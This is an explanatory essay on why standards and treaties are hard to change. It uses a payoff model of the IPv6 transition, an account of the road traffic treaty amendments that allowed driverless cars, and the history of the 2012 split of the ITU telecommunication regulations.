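A game with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the old standard is worth 10 to each network operator, plus 20 times the share of operators who use it. The new standard is worth 15, plus 20 times its own share, and switching to it costs 2. The 20 represents the benefit of reaching other people, which grows as more operators use the same standard, an example of increasing returns.

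If everyone stays, each operator gets 10 + 20 = 30. If everyone moves, each gets 15 + 20 − 2 = 33, so all of them would vote for the move. But an operator that moves alone can reach almost nobody and gets 15 + 0 − 2 = 13.

Let *x* be the share that has already moved. Switching pays when

15 + 20*x* − 2 > 10 + 20(1 − *x*),

which simplifies to 40*x* > 17, or *x* > 42.5%. When 20% have moved, for example, a further operator would get 17 by switching and 26 by staying. Above 42.5% the rest should follow quickly, but somebody has to get the first 42.5% across at a loss. A proposal can therefore have unanimous support and still go nowhere.

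### How address sharing prolonged IPv4

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one public address. A home router gives each phone, laptop and television a private address that works only inside the home. When the laptop requests a web page, the router replaces the laptop's address with its own public one, attaches a number to the connection, and records which device the number belongs to. The reply carries the same number, so the router can pass it to the laptop. Phone and broadband companies do this on a larger scale, sharing a small pool of public addresses among many customers.

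An operator could install NAT without waiting for anyone else, whereas IPv6 was of little use until other networks and websites had it too. APNIC (2026) estimates that about 30 billion devices now share some 3 billion IPv4 addresses. Websites also share addresses, because one server at one address can host many sites and tell them apart by name.

In the game, NAT makes the old standard more valuable. If its basic value rises from 10 to 14, switching is better only when 13 + 20*x* > 34 − 20*x*, so the threshold rises to 52.5%. The group as a whole is then also better off staying, because everyone gets 34 by staying and 33 by moving. The break-even value is 13, where the threshold is exactly 50%. A workaround that raises the old standard's value only to 12 prolongs the use of a standard that everyone would be better off leaving.

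Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite problem, "excess momentum", in which users adopt a new standard too readily and strand those who have invested in the old one. With the old standard at 14, a subsidy that moved 60% of operators to the new standard would lead the rest to follow, and everyone would end up slightly worse off.

Many IETF participants disliked NAT because it broke the principle that any device on the internet can contact any other. A computer outside the home cannot start a connection to the laptop, since the router has no record of where to send the packets. APNIC recounts that the IETF refused to standardise how NAT should behave, perhaps for fear of making it respectable. The refusal did not slow NAT's spread, but without a standard, manufacturers built it in different ways and programmers had to write extra code to handle the differences.

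Engineers did pass up one other way of prolonging IPv4, which was to release about 268 million addresses that have sat unused for decades, reserved for "future use". Proposals to release them lapsed because much existing equipment would have needed changes and the gain was small. At the 2011 growth rate in total allocated addresses, the reserved addresses would have lasted about nineteen months.

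### Running both versions at once

Under the IETF's "dual stack" plan, everyone would add IPv6 while keeping IPv4, then turn IPv4 off once everyone had both. This is layering, with the old rule removed only at the end. It avoids the worst outcome in the game, because an operator that adds IPv6 can still reach everyone.

Running IPv4 and IPv6 side by side also removes most of the reward for adopting IPv6 and the penalty for waiting. Kuerbis and Mueller call the plan's economic flaws "obvious, and fatal". An operator that runs both protocols has to train staff and maintain two sets of firewall rules, and gets no extra revenue for it. Each device still needs an IPv4 address, or a share of one, so the shortage is as bad as before. Operators that don't adopt IPv6 stay fully connected because the adopters pay to remain compatible with them.

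Suppose running both protocols lowers an operator's payoff in the game by a further 1, and an operator gets the new standard's higher value only when it can stop depending on IPv4 addresses. An operator that adds IPv6 then gets 10 + 20 − 2 − 1 = 27, and one that does nothing gets 30. These payoffs are the same whether 5% or 95% of other operators have added IPv6, so there is no longer a threshold after which everyone else quickly adopts it.

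Once an operator has spent the 2 on switching, running both protocols gives it 29. Turning IPv4 off would give it 15 + 20*x*, where *x* is now the share of the internet it can reach over IPv6, so turning it off is better only when *x* exceeds 70%. NAT raises the 10 to 14, and *x* then has to exceed 90%.

The plan was more reasonable in 1994 than it looks now. Kuerbis and Mueller point out that many companies had moved to IPv4 from private office protocols, such as Novell's NetWare, by running both for a while. They think the same approach might have worked for IPv6 if operators had deployed IPv6 rapidly between 1994 and 1996, but IPv4 spread instead, and by 1998 it was too embedded to replace quickly.

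Gateways that translate between the two versions have a similarly mixed effect. In Guérin and Hosanagar's model, new customers receive only IPv6 addresses, and websites decide whether to add IPv6. Without a gateway, the new customers' connections would be nearly useless. But if the gateway works well, websites can reach these customers without IPv6 and have less reason to add it. Guérin and Hosanagar suggest that internet providers could encourage websites to add IPv6 by making direct IPv6 connections better than translated ones.

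### Running out, and buying more

The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011, and the Asia-Pacific registry used up its general supply that April. By the end of 2021, all five regional registries had effectively exhausted theirs. They still had about 3.9 million addresses available at the end of 2025, roughly 0.1% of the total. Operators were supposed to have finished moving to IPv6 before IPv4 addresses ran out, but in 2012 only about 0.5% of users had it.

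Networks that needed more IPv4 addresses began buying them from organisations with spares. APNIC counts 33.4 million addresses transferred in 2025. Its price history, based on one broker's sales, shows that an address cost just under $10 before 2016, between $45 and $60 at the end of 2021, and about $22 on average in early January 2026. Prices have since recovered somewhat. CircleID's *October 2026 IPv4 Market Report* (2026), a sponsored article by the same broker, gives October averages of about $14 an address for the largest blocks and $24 for the smallest.

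A shortage of IPv4 addresses should have raised their price and pushed operators towards IPv6, and until 2021 prices did rise. Amazon was the largest buyer, stocking up for its cloud customers. Once the big data-centre companies had the addresses they needed, demand dropped. IPv6 also held prices down, because most applications use it when they can, so a network that adds it has less traffic to send through its shared IPv4 addresses. Each network that adopts IPv6 therefore makes IPv4 a little cheaper for those that have not, which weakens their incentive to switch.

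Early recipients of large IPv4 address blocks had the most to gain from scarcity because they could sell their addresses, while newer networks had to pay for them. American organisations hold 43.7% of all IPv4 addresses, about 4.7 per person in the United States, compared with 0.03 per person in India.

### Who moved first

Operators differ, although the game treats them as identical. Kuerbis and Mueller argue that not everyone gains by moving last, since otherwise nobody would ever have moved. An established broadband company with enough addresses for its customers can wait, but one that is adding millions of customers has to buy addresses, share them more heavily, or use IPv6.

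Mobile operators were in that position. Running both IPv4 and IPv6 was impractical on third-generation (3G) networks, but the 4G design let operators offer both at no additional cost. APNIC measured a rise in IPv6 use from 0.5% of users in 2012 to 17.4% at the start of 2018. The Indian mobile company Reliance Jio, a newcomer with no old network to protect, deployed IPv6 on a large scale, and the other major Indian providers followed in 2017.

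Government orders have a poorer record. The US government told its agencies to be running IPv6 by 30 June 2008, and Guérin and Hosanagar cite this among many failed efforts to promote or mandate the protocol. In 2015, after years of government mandates and registry urging, claffy and Dhamdhere called the uptake disappointing in *Modeling IPv6 Adoption*, with IPv6 carrying less than 1% of internet traffic. A mandate for government offices alone covers a small part of the internet and gives everyone else little reason to switch.

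Broader national programmes may do better. Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6* attributes the country's progress to two decades of coordinated investment, policy and training. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) mentions Vietnam's announcement that all its networks will support IPv6. Neither source includes a comparison that would separate the effect of policy from that of growing mobile networks.

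### How many people have IPv6

Google measures the share of its users who reach its services over IPv6. Ford (2026), in *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, reports that this share first passed 50% on 28 March 2026, when it reached 50.10%. It had reached 49.56% in June 2025 and then stayed just below 50% for months.

APNIC found that only 42% of internet users could use IPv6 in April 2026. It places a test inside online advertisements to check whether each viewer's device can fetch something available only over IPv6. Google shows these advertisements more in some countries than in others, so APNIC calculates a rate for each country and weights it by the estimated number of internet users there. APNIC attributes most of the gap between its figure and Google's global figure to this weighting, and suggests treating the two as the ends of a likely range.

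Some of the country figures below are Google's for July 2025, as reported in SIDN's *IPv6 capability now past 50 per cent in APAC region as well*.

| Country | Share of users with IPv6 | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 85% | July 2025 | SIDN, from Google |
| Germany | 74% | July 2025 | SIDN, from Google |
| United Kingdom | 51% | July 2025 | SIDN, from Google |
| Netherlands | 36% | July 2025 | SIDN, from Google |
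| China | 54% | End of 2025 | APNIC |
| France | 73% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| India | 72% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| Saudi Arabia | 65% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| Italy | 17% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| Spain | 10% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| Egypt | 4% | Spring 2026 | Ford |
| Brazil | 60% | October 2026 | Telecompaper, from APNIC |

The two French figures probably reflect different methods rather than a fall in use. China's share was only 32% at the start of 2024, so large providers can still move a country to IPv6 quickly.

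A shortage of IPv4 addresses explains only some of these differences. This explanation fits India and also the United States, where adoption was flat from mid-2019 to 2024. It does not fit Europe, where Italy and Spain have fewer IPv4 addresses per person than France or Germany but have adopted much less IPv6.

Websites that support IPv6 often still depend on IPv4. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* tested the 100,000 most popular websites and found that 34,932 were reachable over IPv6. Nearly three-quarters of those depended on something available only over IPv4, such as an image or a script on another company's server, leaving 10,308 that worked fully over IPv6.

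### Whether the delay was a failure

According to Huston's *What's going on with IPv6?* (2025), nobody in the early 1990s imagined that the move would take more than five years. In 2024, APNIC extended the trend since 2020 in a straight line and projected that the move would finish in late 2045. This assumes that operators keep behaving as they have. A rush to adopt IPv6 could bring the date forward, but dual stack gives laggards little reason to hurry, and Kuerbis and Mueller found that operators decided almost independently of one another. In *The hidden standards war* (2020), the journal version of their study, they expected a "mixed world" of both protocols for the foreseeable future.

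APNIC denies that the long wait shows a failure. Operators had spent heavily on IPv4 networks and sensibly wanted to get their money's worth, while newcomers without such investments often chose IPv6. *The IPv6 transition* also argues that the internet stopped needing what IPv6 provides. Most people now use it to fetch films, messages and web pages from large companies' servers, which are often close to them. Their devices find these services by name and do not need permanent addresses of their own. On this view, the industry was not short-sighted, because it solved the problem another way.

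This is a good defence of the individual operators. It is harder to say whether the result was also good for everyone, because NAT has changed what people build. Programs that could not work behind NAT fell out of use, so today's programs run well on IPv4 partly because of the delay. One reader of *The IPv6 transition* objected that the internet was meant to let any machine contact any other, and that it now depends on a few huge companies. Geoff Huston, APNIC's chief scientist, partly agreed and described the outcome as "massively centralised, largely privatised".

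In the game's terms, the two sides disagree about whether address sharing raised the old standard's value above 13. The costs of NAT equipment and purchased addresses are fairly easy to add up, but the value of the programs that nobody wrote because they would not have worked behind a shared address is hard to estimate and could be large or close to nothing.

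## Road traffic treaties: the rule that every vehicle must have a driver

Nobody could order network operators to adopt IPv6, but governments that share a treaty usually have a procedure for changing its rules. Two road traffic treaties, from 1949 and 1968, both require every vehicle to have a driver but have different amendment procedures. A 2022 amendment to the 1968 treaty accommodated driverless cars, while the 1949 treaty has never changed.

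Many governments had little reason to ask for an amendment to the old text because they believe it already allows driverless cars. The different outcomes therefore don't prove that one procedure works and the other doesn't.

### Two treaties and one rule

The Convention on Road Traffic, which states negotiated in Geneva in 1949, lets people drive in each other's countries under broadly similar rules. Its Article 8 provides that "Every vehicle or combination of vehicles proceeding as a unit shall have a driver" and requires drivers to "at all times be able to control their vehicles or guide their animals". A longer convention with the same name followed in Vienna in 1968. Its Article 8 provides that "Every moving vehicle or combination of vehicles shall have a driver", and that the driver must always be able to control it.

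The second treaty exists partly because the first, the United Nations' 1949 *Convention on Road Traffic*, was hard to amend. Austria proposed amendments in 1962 and France in 1964, but neither proposal met the treaty's conditions, according to the treaty's status page. In *New Technologies and Old Treaties*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2020) recounts that concern about the amendment procedure led the UN's Economic and Social Council to call a conference in the 1960s to write a replacement.

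The 1968 treaty only partly replaced the 1949 one. In 2020, Smith counted 52 states that belonged only to the 1949 treaty, 34 that belonged only to the 1968 treaty and 47 that belonged to both. The United States, Japan, India and Australia belong only to the 1949 treaty, and Germany and Brazil only to the 1968 treaty. States are still joining the 1949 treaty, most recently Bahrain in 2025, and it now has 103 parties.

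France and Sweden belong to both the 1949 and 1968 treaties and follow the 1968 rules with each other. Some governments think that France must still follow the 1949 rules with Japan, which has joined only the older treaty. Others argue that the old treaty no longer binds any state that has joined the new one. This dispute would matter little if the 1949 treaty were easy to amend, or if the two driver rules were less alike.

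### What counts as a driver

Smith describes three readings of the driver rule. Suppose a passenger gets into a taxi with no one at the wheel and types in an address.

- On the strictest reading, a driver is a human who can steer, brake and accelerate. The taxi has no driver, so it breaks the rule.
- On a broader reading, a human who controls the trip in a more general way, such as by choosing the destination or telling the car to stop, is also a driver. The passenger can therefore be the driver.
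- On the third reading, the treaties do not contemplate automated driving, so the driver rule does not apply to it.

The strict reading tends to appeal to countries that joined the 1968 treaty, copied its provisions into their traffic laws, and have civil law systems, which rely on written codes. The other two readings appeal more to common law countries, where courts make more of the law, and to members of the 1949 treaty. Smith notes exceptions. He also mentions other possible drivers, including the software and the company behind it. He finds the company plausible because it will probably keep supervising and updating its cars after selling them.

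Even some governments that held the strict reading supported automated driving at home without waiting for an amendment. Of these, some pointed out that an amendment seemed imminent, and others argued that the treaties exempted certain limited activities.

### When silence means no, and when it means yes

The 1949 treaty counts a government that does not reply as not having accepted an amendment. The United Nations' *Proposition d'amendement aux articles 8 et 22* (2015), a notice to governments about one proposal, sets out the procedure:

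1. A state sends its proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who forwards it to all the parties.
2. The parties have four months to reply that they accept the amendment, reject it or want a conference to discuss it.
3. If at least two-thirds of all the parties accept, the Secretary-General announces the result. The amendment takes effect within 90 days, except for parties that object in that time.
4. If at least a quarter of the parties ask for a conference instead, the Secretary-General calls one. The conference can adopt the amendment by a two-thirds majority, but two-thirds of all the parties must still accept it afterwards.

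The treaty has 103 parties, so an amendment needs 69 acceptances. A conference can also decide, by a two-thirds majority, that any state that rejects the amendment and has not accepted it within a year of it taking effect must leave the treaty.

The 1968 treaty uses tacit acceptance. The British Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* describes how this works:

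1. The Secretary-General circulates the proposed text.
2. The parties have twelve months to reject it or ask for a conference.
3. If fewer than a third of them do either, the treaty treats the amendment as accepted. It takes effect six months later for everyone except those that rejected it or asked for a conference.

Suppose that each treaty has 90 parties, and that 10 accept a proposal, 5 object and 75 say nothing.

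| | 1949 procedure | 1968 procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that matter | 10 acceptances | 5 objections |
| Threshold | 60 acceptances to pass | 30 objections to stop it |
| Result | Fails, 50 acceptances short | Passes |
| Parties that follow the new text | None | 85 |

The difference comes entirely from the 75 silent governments. If all 90 parties replied with a yes or a no, a proposal would need 60 acceptances under the 1949 procedure and 61 under the 1968 one, where 30 objections are enough to stop it. The older procedure is harder to satisfy because dozens of transport ministries must answer a letter about something they may not care about, not because it requires unusually wide support. Neither treaty lets a single state block an amendment, as a consensus rule would.

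The example is close to what happens in practice. The United Nations status page for the 1968 treaty lists only four states that accepted the driverless car amendment in writing: Finland, Switzerland, Britain and the Netherlands. The treaty had about 85 parties at the time, so a two-thirds rule would have required 57. However, the other governments knew they did not need to write, and some would surely have done so if the amendment had depended on it.

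Tacit acceptance also lets governments opt out of the parts they dislike. In 1993, a large set of amendments that Poland had proposed to the 1968 treaty took effect. Germany reserved the right not to set speed limits on certain categories of roads. Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected a rule on who gives way when cars join a motorway, and Finland declared that it was not bound by it. The other amendments still took effect for these countries. The ozone treaty is stricter, since it lets a majority adjust some controls for all members.

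The drawback is that a government can take on an obligation by doing nothing. The Dutch constitution required parliament to approve the driverless car amendment before it could bind the country, according to *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2021) in the official treaty series, the Tractatenblad. The Netherlands sent its acceptance on 13 January 2022, the day before the deadline. A government with a slower parliament would have had to object or risk being bound before its lawmakers voted.

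### From driver assistance to driverless cars

The Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which administers both treaties, has had automation on its agenda since about 2001. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), although countries outside Europe also take part.

Driver assistance was the first problem to be solved. Some systems control part of a car's behaviour in place of the driver, which might conflict with the rule that drivers must always be able to control their vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Consistency between the Convention on Road Traffic (1968) and Vehicle Technical Regulations* (2014) records a proposal to remove the conflict. According to Tractatenblad (2016), Belgium, Germany, France, Italy and Austria sponsored an amendment to the 1968 treaty, which the Secretary-General circulated in September 2014.

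The amendment took effect in March 2016. It provides that assistance systems "shall be deemed to be in conformity with" the control rule if they meet international technical standards, or if the driver can override them or switch them off. It was still written for cars with a driver inside, so it did not settle whether an empty taxi would comply with the treaty.

In 2018 the forum adopted a soft-law resolution on highly and fully automated vehicles. It recommends, for example, that an automated driving system should obey traffic rules and react to unforeseen situations in a way that minimises danger. The members adopted it by consensus, but those who read the treaties flexibly took it as evidence that automated driving was already legal, while those who read them strictly saw it as a first step towards an amendment.

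Some of the second group were getting impatient, because if the technology was ready before the law, countries that felt bound by the strict reading would fall behind those that did not. Smith reports hints that the impatient countries might send an amendment to the Secretary-General without the forum's support, withdraw from the treaty, or withdraw and rejoin with a reservation. Other participants worried more that countries might let driverless cars onto the roads anyway and make the treaties look irrelevant.

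By early 2020 the forum had a tentative compromise, which became Article 34bis of the 1968 treaty. The forum adopted it in September 2020, and the Secretary-General circulated it on 14 January 2021. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* in the Dutch treaty database, Verdragenbank.

The change took 21 years, counting from the forum's first discussions. That probably overstates how hard the rule was to change, because in 2001 there were no driverless cars for the treaty to restrict. It took about eight years from the driver assistance proposal of 2014, when governments first wanted a specific change. The formal procedure took only eighteen months of either period. The rest was spent on developing the technology and reaching a consensus in the forum, which tacit acceptance does not speed up.

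### An amendment that both sides could read their own way

Article 34bis provides that the driver requirement is "deemed to be satisfied while the vehicle is using an automated driving system". The system must comply with the technical regulations and operating laws of the country where the vehicle is, and with any international technical rules that apply there.

UNECE's *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (2020) defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that carries out all the real-time work of moving a vehicle on a sustained basis. This includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. Driver assistance remains under the 2016 amendment.

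The word "deemed" made agreement possible. Deeming a requirement satisfied means treating it as satisfied, whether or not it otherwise would be. Governments that read the driver rule strictly can say that driverless cars used to break it and that Article 34bis changed the law, while those that read it flexibly can say the article only confirms that driverless cars were always allowed. Both can vote for the same sentence and let driverless cars onto their roads.

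Earlier suggestions would have exempted automated vehicles from the driver rule in the 1968 treaty. This would have worked well enough for that treaty alone, but it would have caused trouble under the 1949 treaty, which contains almost the same rule and would have had no exemption. Exemptions are needed only from rules that apply, so adding one would have implied that the driver rule otherwise prohibits driverless cars. Britain, for example, belongs to both treaties and could have had to argue that a car has a driver under one but not under the other.

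The British government had particular reason to prefer the ambiguous wording because it maintained that both treaties already allowed driverless cars. In its memorandum, it called the amendment "merely clarificatory" but also reported that Britain had taken a leading role in proposing a draft that suited its requirements. Although it believed it needed no amendment, it had an interest in making sure that other countries' amendment did not undermine its position.

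Smith thinks the ambiguity was useful because it preserved the forum's habit of working by consensus and shifted the discussion from whether driverless cars are legal to what would make them reasonably safe. The forum had some experience with loose wording. The English version of a 2006 amendment instructs drivers to "minimize" activities other than driving, but in the French version they must avoid them, and in the Russian they should avoid them. The forum later identified circumstances in which drivers may do other things.

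Wording that merely treats a car as though it had a driver leaves the original question open and gives little guidance on who is responsible in a crash. National law still has to decide who takes on the driver's duties.

The last sentence of Article 34bis limits the article's effect to the territory of the country whose rules the vehicle meets. If Germany permitted driverless lorries and Poland did not, Poland could still require a human driver in any lorry arriving from Germany. The sponsors explained that no party should have to accept automated vehicles, or take steps to prevent them, merely because another party allows them.

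Because of this limit, governments that did not want driverless cars gave up little by accepting the amendment, which probably helps explain why so few objected. Carmakers and the countries that wanted to move early gained legal certainty. The losers were mainly companies hoping to run automated vehicles across borders. The 1949 and 1968 treaties were meant to make international traffic easier through uniform rules, but Article 34bis lets each country decide for itself.

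### Rules for building the vehicles

Article 34bis left the safety conditions to other rules. The most important of these came in June 2026 from another UNECE body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which deals with how manufacturers build vehicles rather than how people drive them. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* describes the Forum's new regulation as the first global one for fully autonomous driving systems.

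The regulation requires a system to drive at least as well as a competent human. A manufacturer must have an audited process for managing safety throughout the system's life, and must show through simulations, track tests and road trials that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The car must record safety data, and the manufacturer must monitor and report how it performs after sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which collects the forum's documents, reports that the rules rely more on these methods than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That should make the rules easier to apply to future designs, but it also gives more discretion to the authorities who judge the evidence.

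The forum produced two versions because countries approve cars differently. Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement, under which most countries have an authority that approves each type of vehicle. A companion text belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum settled on a four-fifths majority for votes under the revised 1958 agreement, so a single objector cannot block a regulation there.

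The forum also had to revise many of its older regulations. Expert groups checked them for anything that would not work in an automated vehicle, and by June 2026 they had submitted 92 amendments to 88 regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A list in a Council of the EU paper includes the regulations on brakes, steering and mirrors. The amendments clarify how the regulations apply to automated vehicles, including those without the usual driver controls.

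These 88 regulations are a good example of an installed base. Most of the legal debate was about the treaty clause, but engineers had also built the assumption of a human driver into decades of technical rules, and changing the treaty in 2022 did not change any of those rules. The example is fairly mild, because one forum was responsible for all the regulations and could amend them together.

The new rules are still developing. The forum expects to vote in March 2027 on a document on how to interpret them. A working group on the regulation is due to hold its first meeting in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to its agenda on GlobalAutoRegs. Its members have already asked for authority to draft amendments. China has based its national regulation on the global text but added more detailed requirements, so manufacturers may still have to modify cars to sell them everywhere.

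A separate treaty on automated vehicles in traffic is less advanced. UN experts have been drafting a new legal instrument, and their timetable scheduled a further meeting for 8 December 2025 (United Nations, *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument*, 2025). Smith explains that a new treaty is attractive because it could turn the 2018 recommendations into binding obligations without reopening the old texts. But governments that hold the strict reading would still be bound by the old driver rule in relation to any party that stayed out of the new treaty.

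### Did the procedure make the difference?

The 1949 treaty's amendment procedure seems to have worked poorly. The treaty has never been amended, despite at least four proposals, while governments have accepted six sets of amendments to the 1968 treaty since 1992. No party rejected the most recent set, according to the United Nations' *Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32* (2024).

The most useful evidence is a pair of proposals on nearly the same subject. While the driver assistance amendment to the 1968 treaty was pending, its supporters also tried to change the 1949 treaty. GlobalAutoRegs' *Amendments to Article 8 and Article 22* (2014) lists a draft from December 2014. Austria, Belgium, France and Italy submitted the proposal in October 2015. The same four countries and Germany had sponsored the amendment to the 1968 treaty, but Germany has never joined the 1949 treaty.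 The four-month deadline passed in March 2016, the same month the amendment to the 1968 treaty took effect. More than ten years later, the UN still lists no acceptance of the proposal to amend the 1949 treaty.

The 1949 treaty had 96 parties at the time, so the proposal needed 64 acceptances. Under the 1968 procedure, it would have passed unless 32 governments had objected or asked for a conference. Governments rarely object to amendments of the 1968 treaty, so 32 objections seem unlikely. The procedure therefore very probably decided whether the text changed.

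The main argument against this conclusion is that the parties to the 1949 treaty did not want an amendment. The Department for Transport wrote that there had been no pressure for one among them. This is a slight exaggeration, but only four of the 96 parties had proposed one, a few years earlier. Countries that interpret the rules flexibly are also more common in the 1949 treaty than in the other, so its members would probably have asked for fewer changes even under an easier procedure.

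But the lack of demand for an amendment may be partly a result of the amendment procedure. Smith observes that when a solution looks achievable, people become interested in readings of the law that would justify it. A government that cannot realistically amend a treaty has a strong incentive to conclude that the treaty doesn't need to change. If the 1949 treaty had been easier to amend, more of its members might have decided that the driver rule was a problem.

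The replies governments sent in the four months after November 2015 would help distinguish between these explanations. Many rejections would suggest that governments disliked the amendment or thought it unnecessary. If very few governments replied, the requirement for positive acceptance was more likely the obstacle, although some may have stayed silent because they saw no need to act.

The difference between the two texts has had less effect in practice than one might expect. The United States belongs only to the 1949 treaty, yet driverless cars already operate in San Francisco. Reinterpreting the 1949 treaty has achieved much of what Article 34bis does for members of the 1968 treaty. A country in the 1949 treaty that wants more certainty can join the 1968 one, though this would not settle its obligations to countries that belong only to the older treaty.

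Relying on reinterpretation is still riskier than amending the treaties, because a court could adopt the strict reading and decide that a passenger who types in an address is not a driver. Smith suggests that this risk could shrink over time, since widespread automated driving would become a strong argument that the treaties allow it.

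## The telecommunications treaty that split in two

Governments wrote a second road traffic treaty partly because the first was hard to amend, but they ended up with two versions of the telecommunications treaty while trying to revise it. At a conference in Dubai in December 2012, 89 of the 144 delegations entitled to vote signed a new version of the International Telecommunication Regulations of 1988. The others kept the old text, and the two groups have not agreed on a single version in three rounds of review since then.

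### What the 1988 treaty did

The Regulations are a treaty of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency with 194 member states that began as a telegraph union in 1865. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WATTC-88)* explains that the 1988 version, which 122 countries signed, merged separate rules for telegraphs and telephones. The treaty set general principles for connecting national networks, providing international services and charging for them. It also confirmed that a government may suspend international services but must notify the ITU's Secretary-General if it does.

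Most carriers were state-owned at the time, and many had a national monopoly. A call from France to Morocco needed both countries' carriers, which had to share the revenue. They agreed on an accounting rate, a price per minute that they normally split equally. Suppose the rate was $1, French callers spent 10 million minutes on calls to Morocco, and Moroccan callers spent 4 million on calls to France. The French carrier would owe $5 million and the Moroccan carrier $2 million, so the French carrier would pay the difference of $3 million. Carriers that received more calls than they sent, many of them in poorer countries, could earn a lot this way.

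The system mattered less once several private carriers competed in each country. A French company could then look for the cheapest way to deliver its calls and sign an ordinary commercial contract. ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2018) cites figures from the American regulator on telephone traffic between the United States and other countries. The share that carriers settled under the treaty's accounting rules fell from 86% in 1998 to 0.5% by 2012. Internet networks also exchanged data under their own contracts.

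None of this required an amendment, because the treaty allowed "special arrangements" outside its ordinary rules. Some governments credit that provision with helping the internet grow, while others credit competition and investment. The provision also let carriers that disliked the accounting system stop using it. Those that still relied on it were mostly in developing countries.

### The Dubai conference

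Pressure for a review had begun by 2006, when the ITU's members adopted the first version of Resolution 146. The latest version is ITU's *Periodic review of the International Telecommunication Regulations* (2022). Changing the treaty requires a special conference, and members decide whether to call one at the plenipotentiary, the ITU's highest meeting, which takes place every four years.

Governments disagreed about the purpose of the Dubai conference before it opened. According to *Internet governance revising the international telecommunication regulations* (2013), by EuroISPA, an association of European internet providers, some governments wanted major changes that would extend economic and other regulation to the internet. The United States wanted only minor updates and no new powers.

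Delegates from 151 states brought 1,275 proposals. They could not agree to regulate the internet explicitly, and the final treaty does not mention it. The remaining dispute was over provisions that might cover it anyway, which ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai* describes:

- On security, states must "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks.
- On spam, they should try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" and limit the effect on international services.
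- The treaty applies to "authorized operating agencies", meaning operators that a government has authorised or recognised to offer international services to the public.

To reassure the doubters, the drafters removed the word "spam" and added a sentence stating that the treaty does not address content. They also replaced detailed provisions on how operators exchange and pay for traffic with a non-binding resolution on the subject.

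These concessions did not satisfy the states that refused to sign, which included the United States, Canada, Australia, Norway, Switzerland and members of the European Union. Digital Watch's *International telecommunication regulations (WCIT-12)* sets out their objections. The wording on operators could extend the treaty to internet service providers. Network security and unsolicited messages are part of cybersecurity in general, so it is hard to read those articles as covering only traditional telecommunications. The treaty also defines telecommunication as any transmission of signs, sounds or "intelligence of any nature", which seems broad enough to include internet traffic.

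The last objection applies equally to the treaty that the refusing countries kept, because the definition has not changed since 1988. Their better argument was that the new articles on security and spam gave governments a reason to use the broad definition.

Those who signed thought the new text was modest and useful. In *The International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs)*, Selim, an Egyptian official who later chaired a review of the treaty, describes 90% of it as uncontroversial. Among other things, the new version calls for clearer prices for using a mobile phone abroad, better access for people with disabilities and less electronic waste. The ITU's Secretary-General, Hamadoun Touré, pointed out that the signers represented most of the world's people and the great majority of those without a connection. Members who defended the new version in later reviews argued that some places still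 lacked competition. In their view, some companies still dominate cross-border services, and only international rules can deal with them.

Delegates also clashed over human rights. They agreed to a sentence in the preamble committing states to respect their human rights obligations, but some then asked to add a right for states to access international telecommunication services. Opponents answered that "human rights are for individuals, not for States" and that a telecommunications conference should not invent new ones. The conference settled the matter by a vote, and the final preamble includes the right.

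The majority could adopt a new text by vote, but that text would bind only the states that accepted it. Under a strict consensus rule, the objectors could have blocked any new version. The new version took effect in January 2015, nine years after the 2006 resolution. Twenty years after that resolution, the old version still applies to the states that have stayed out.

### Which version applies

The ITU's legal adviser told the first expert group that the usual law on successive treaties decides which version applies.

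| Two states dealing with each other | Version that applies |
|---|---|
| Both have joined the 2012 version | 2012 |
| One has joined both versions, the other only the 1988 version | 1988 |
| Both have joined only the 1988 version | 1988 |
| One has joined only the 2012 version, the other only the 1988 version | Neither |

The last combination can arise if a state never joined the 1988 treaty or has since withdrawn from it.

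Even if most delegations sign a new version of a treaty, it can therefore apply to a minority of the pairs among them. The 144 delegations form 10,296 possible pairs. If the 89 that signed (62%) all joined the new version and no others did, it would apply to 3,916 pairs, or 38%.

In practice, the difference between the versions seems small. The articles on security and spam only ask states to try, so it would be hard to show that a government had broken them. A country outside the new treaty can pass its own laws on roaming prices or electronic waste. Selim notes that people in such countries may not benefit from the new provisions, but that depends on whether their governments have passed similar laws.

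A state that joins a version may not follow it, either. One operator told the first expert group that several countries where it worked ignored the treaty's tax provision, which appears in both versions, and that this was hurting its business.

Some members worry that the two versions will conflict. The legal adviser replied that two rules can differ without conflicting. They conflict only when they impose incompatible requirements in the same situation, and the law of treaties then determines which one applies. By 2018, members who saw no problem were pointing out that nobody had produced an example of a conflict. This was weak evidence at the time, because the new version had been in force for only three years, but opponents of a further revision were still making the same argument in 2026.

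### Three rounds of review

The ITU has since set up three expert groups on the Regulations, which met sixteen times between February 2017 and January 2026. They were open to all member states and to companies and other organisations that belong to the ITU. None had the power to change the treaty.

The first group reported in 2018 that some members thought the treaty was irrelevant and others thought it needed updating for new services. At that year's plenipotentiary, Arab states, with African support, proposed another treaty conference. According to ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, the proposal did not get enough backing, and members compromised on a second expert group. Members then asked for a third group at the 2022 plenipotentiary.

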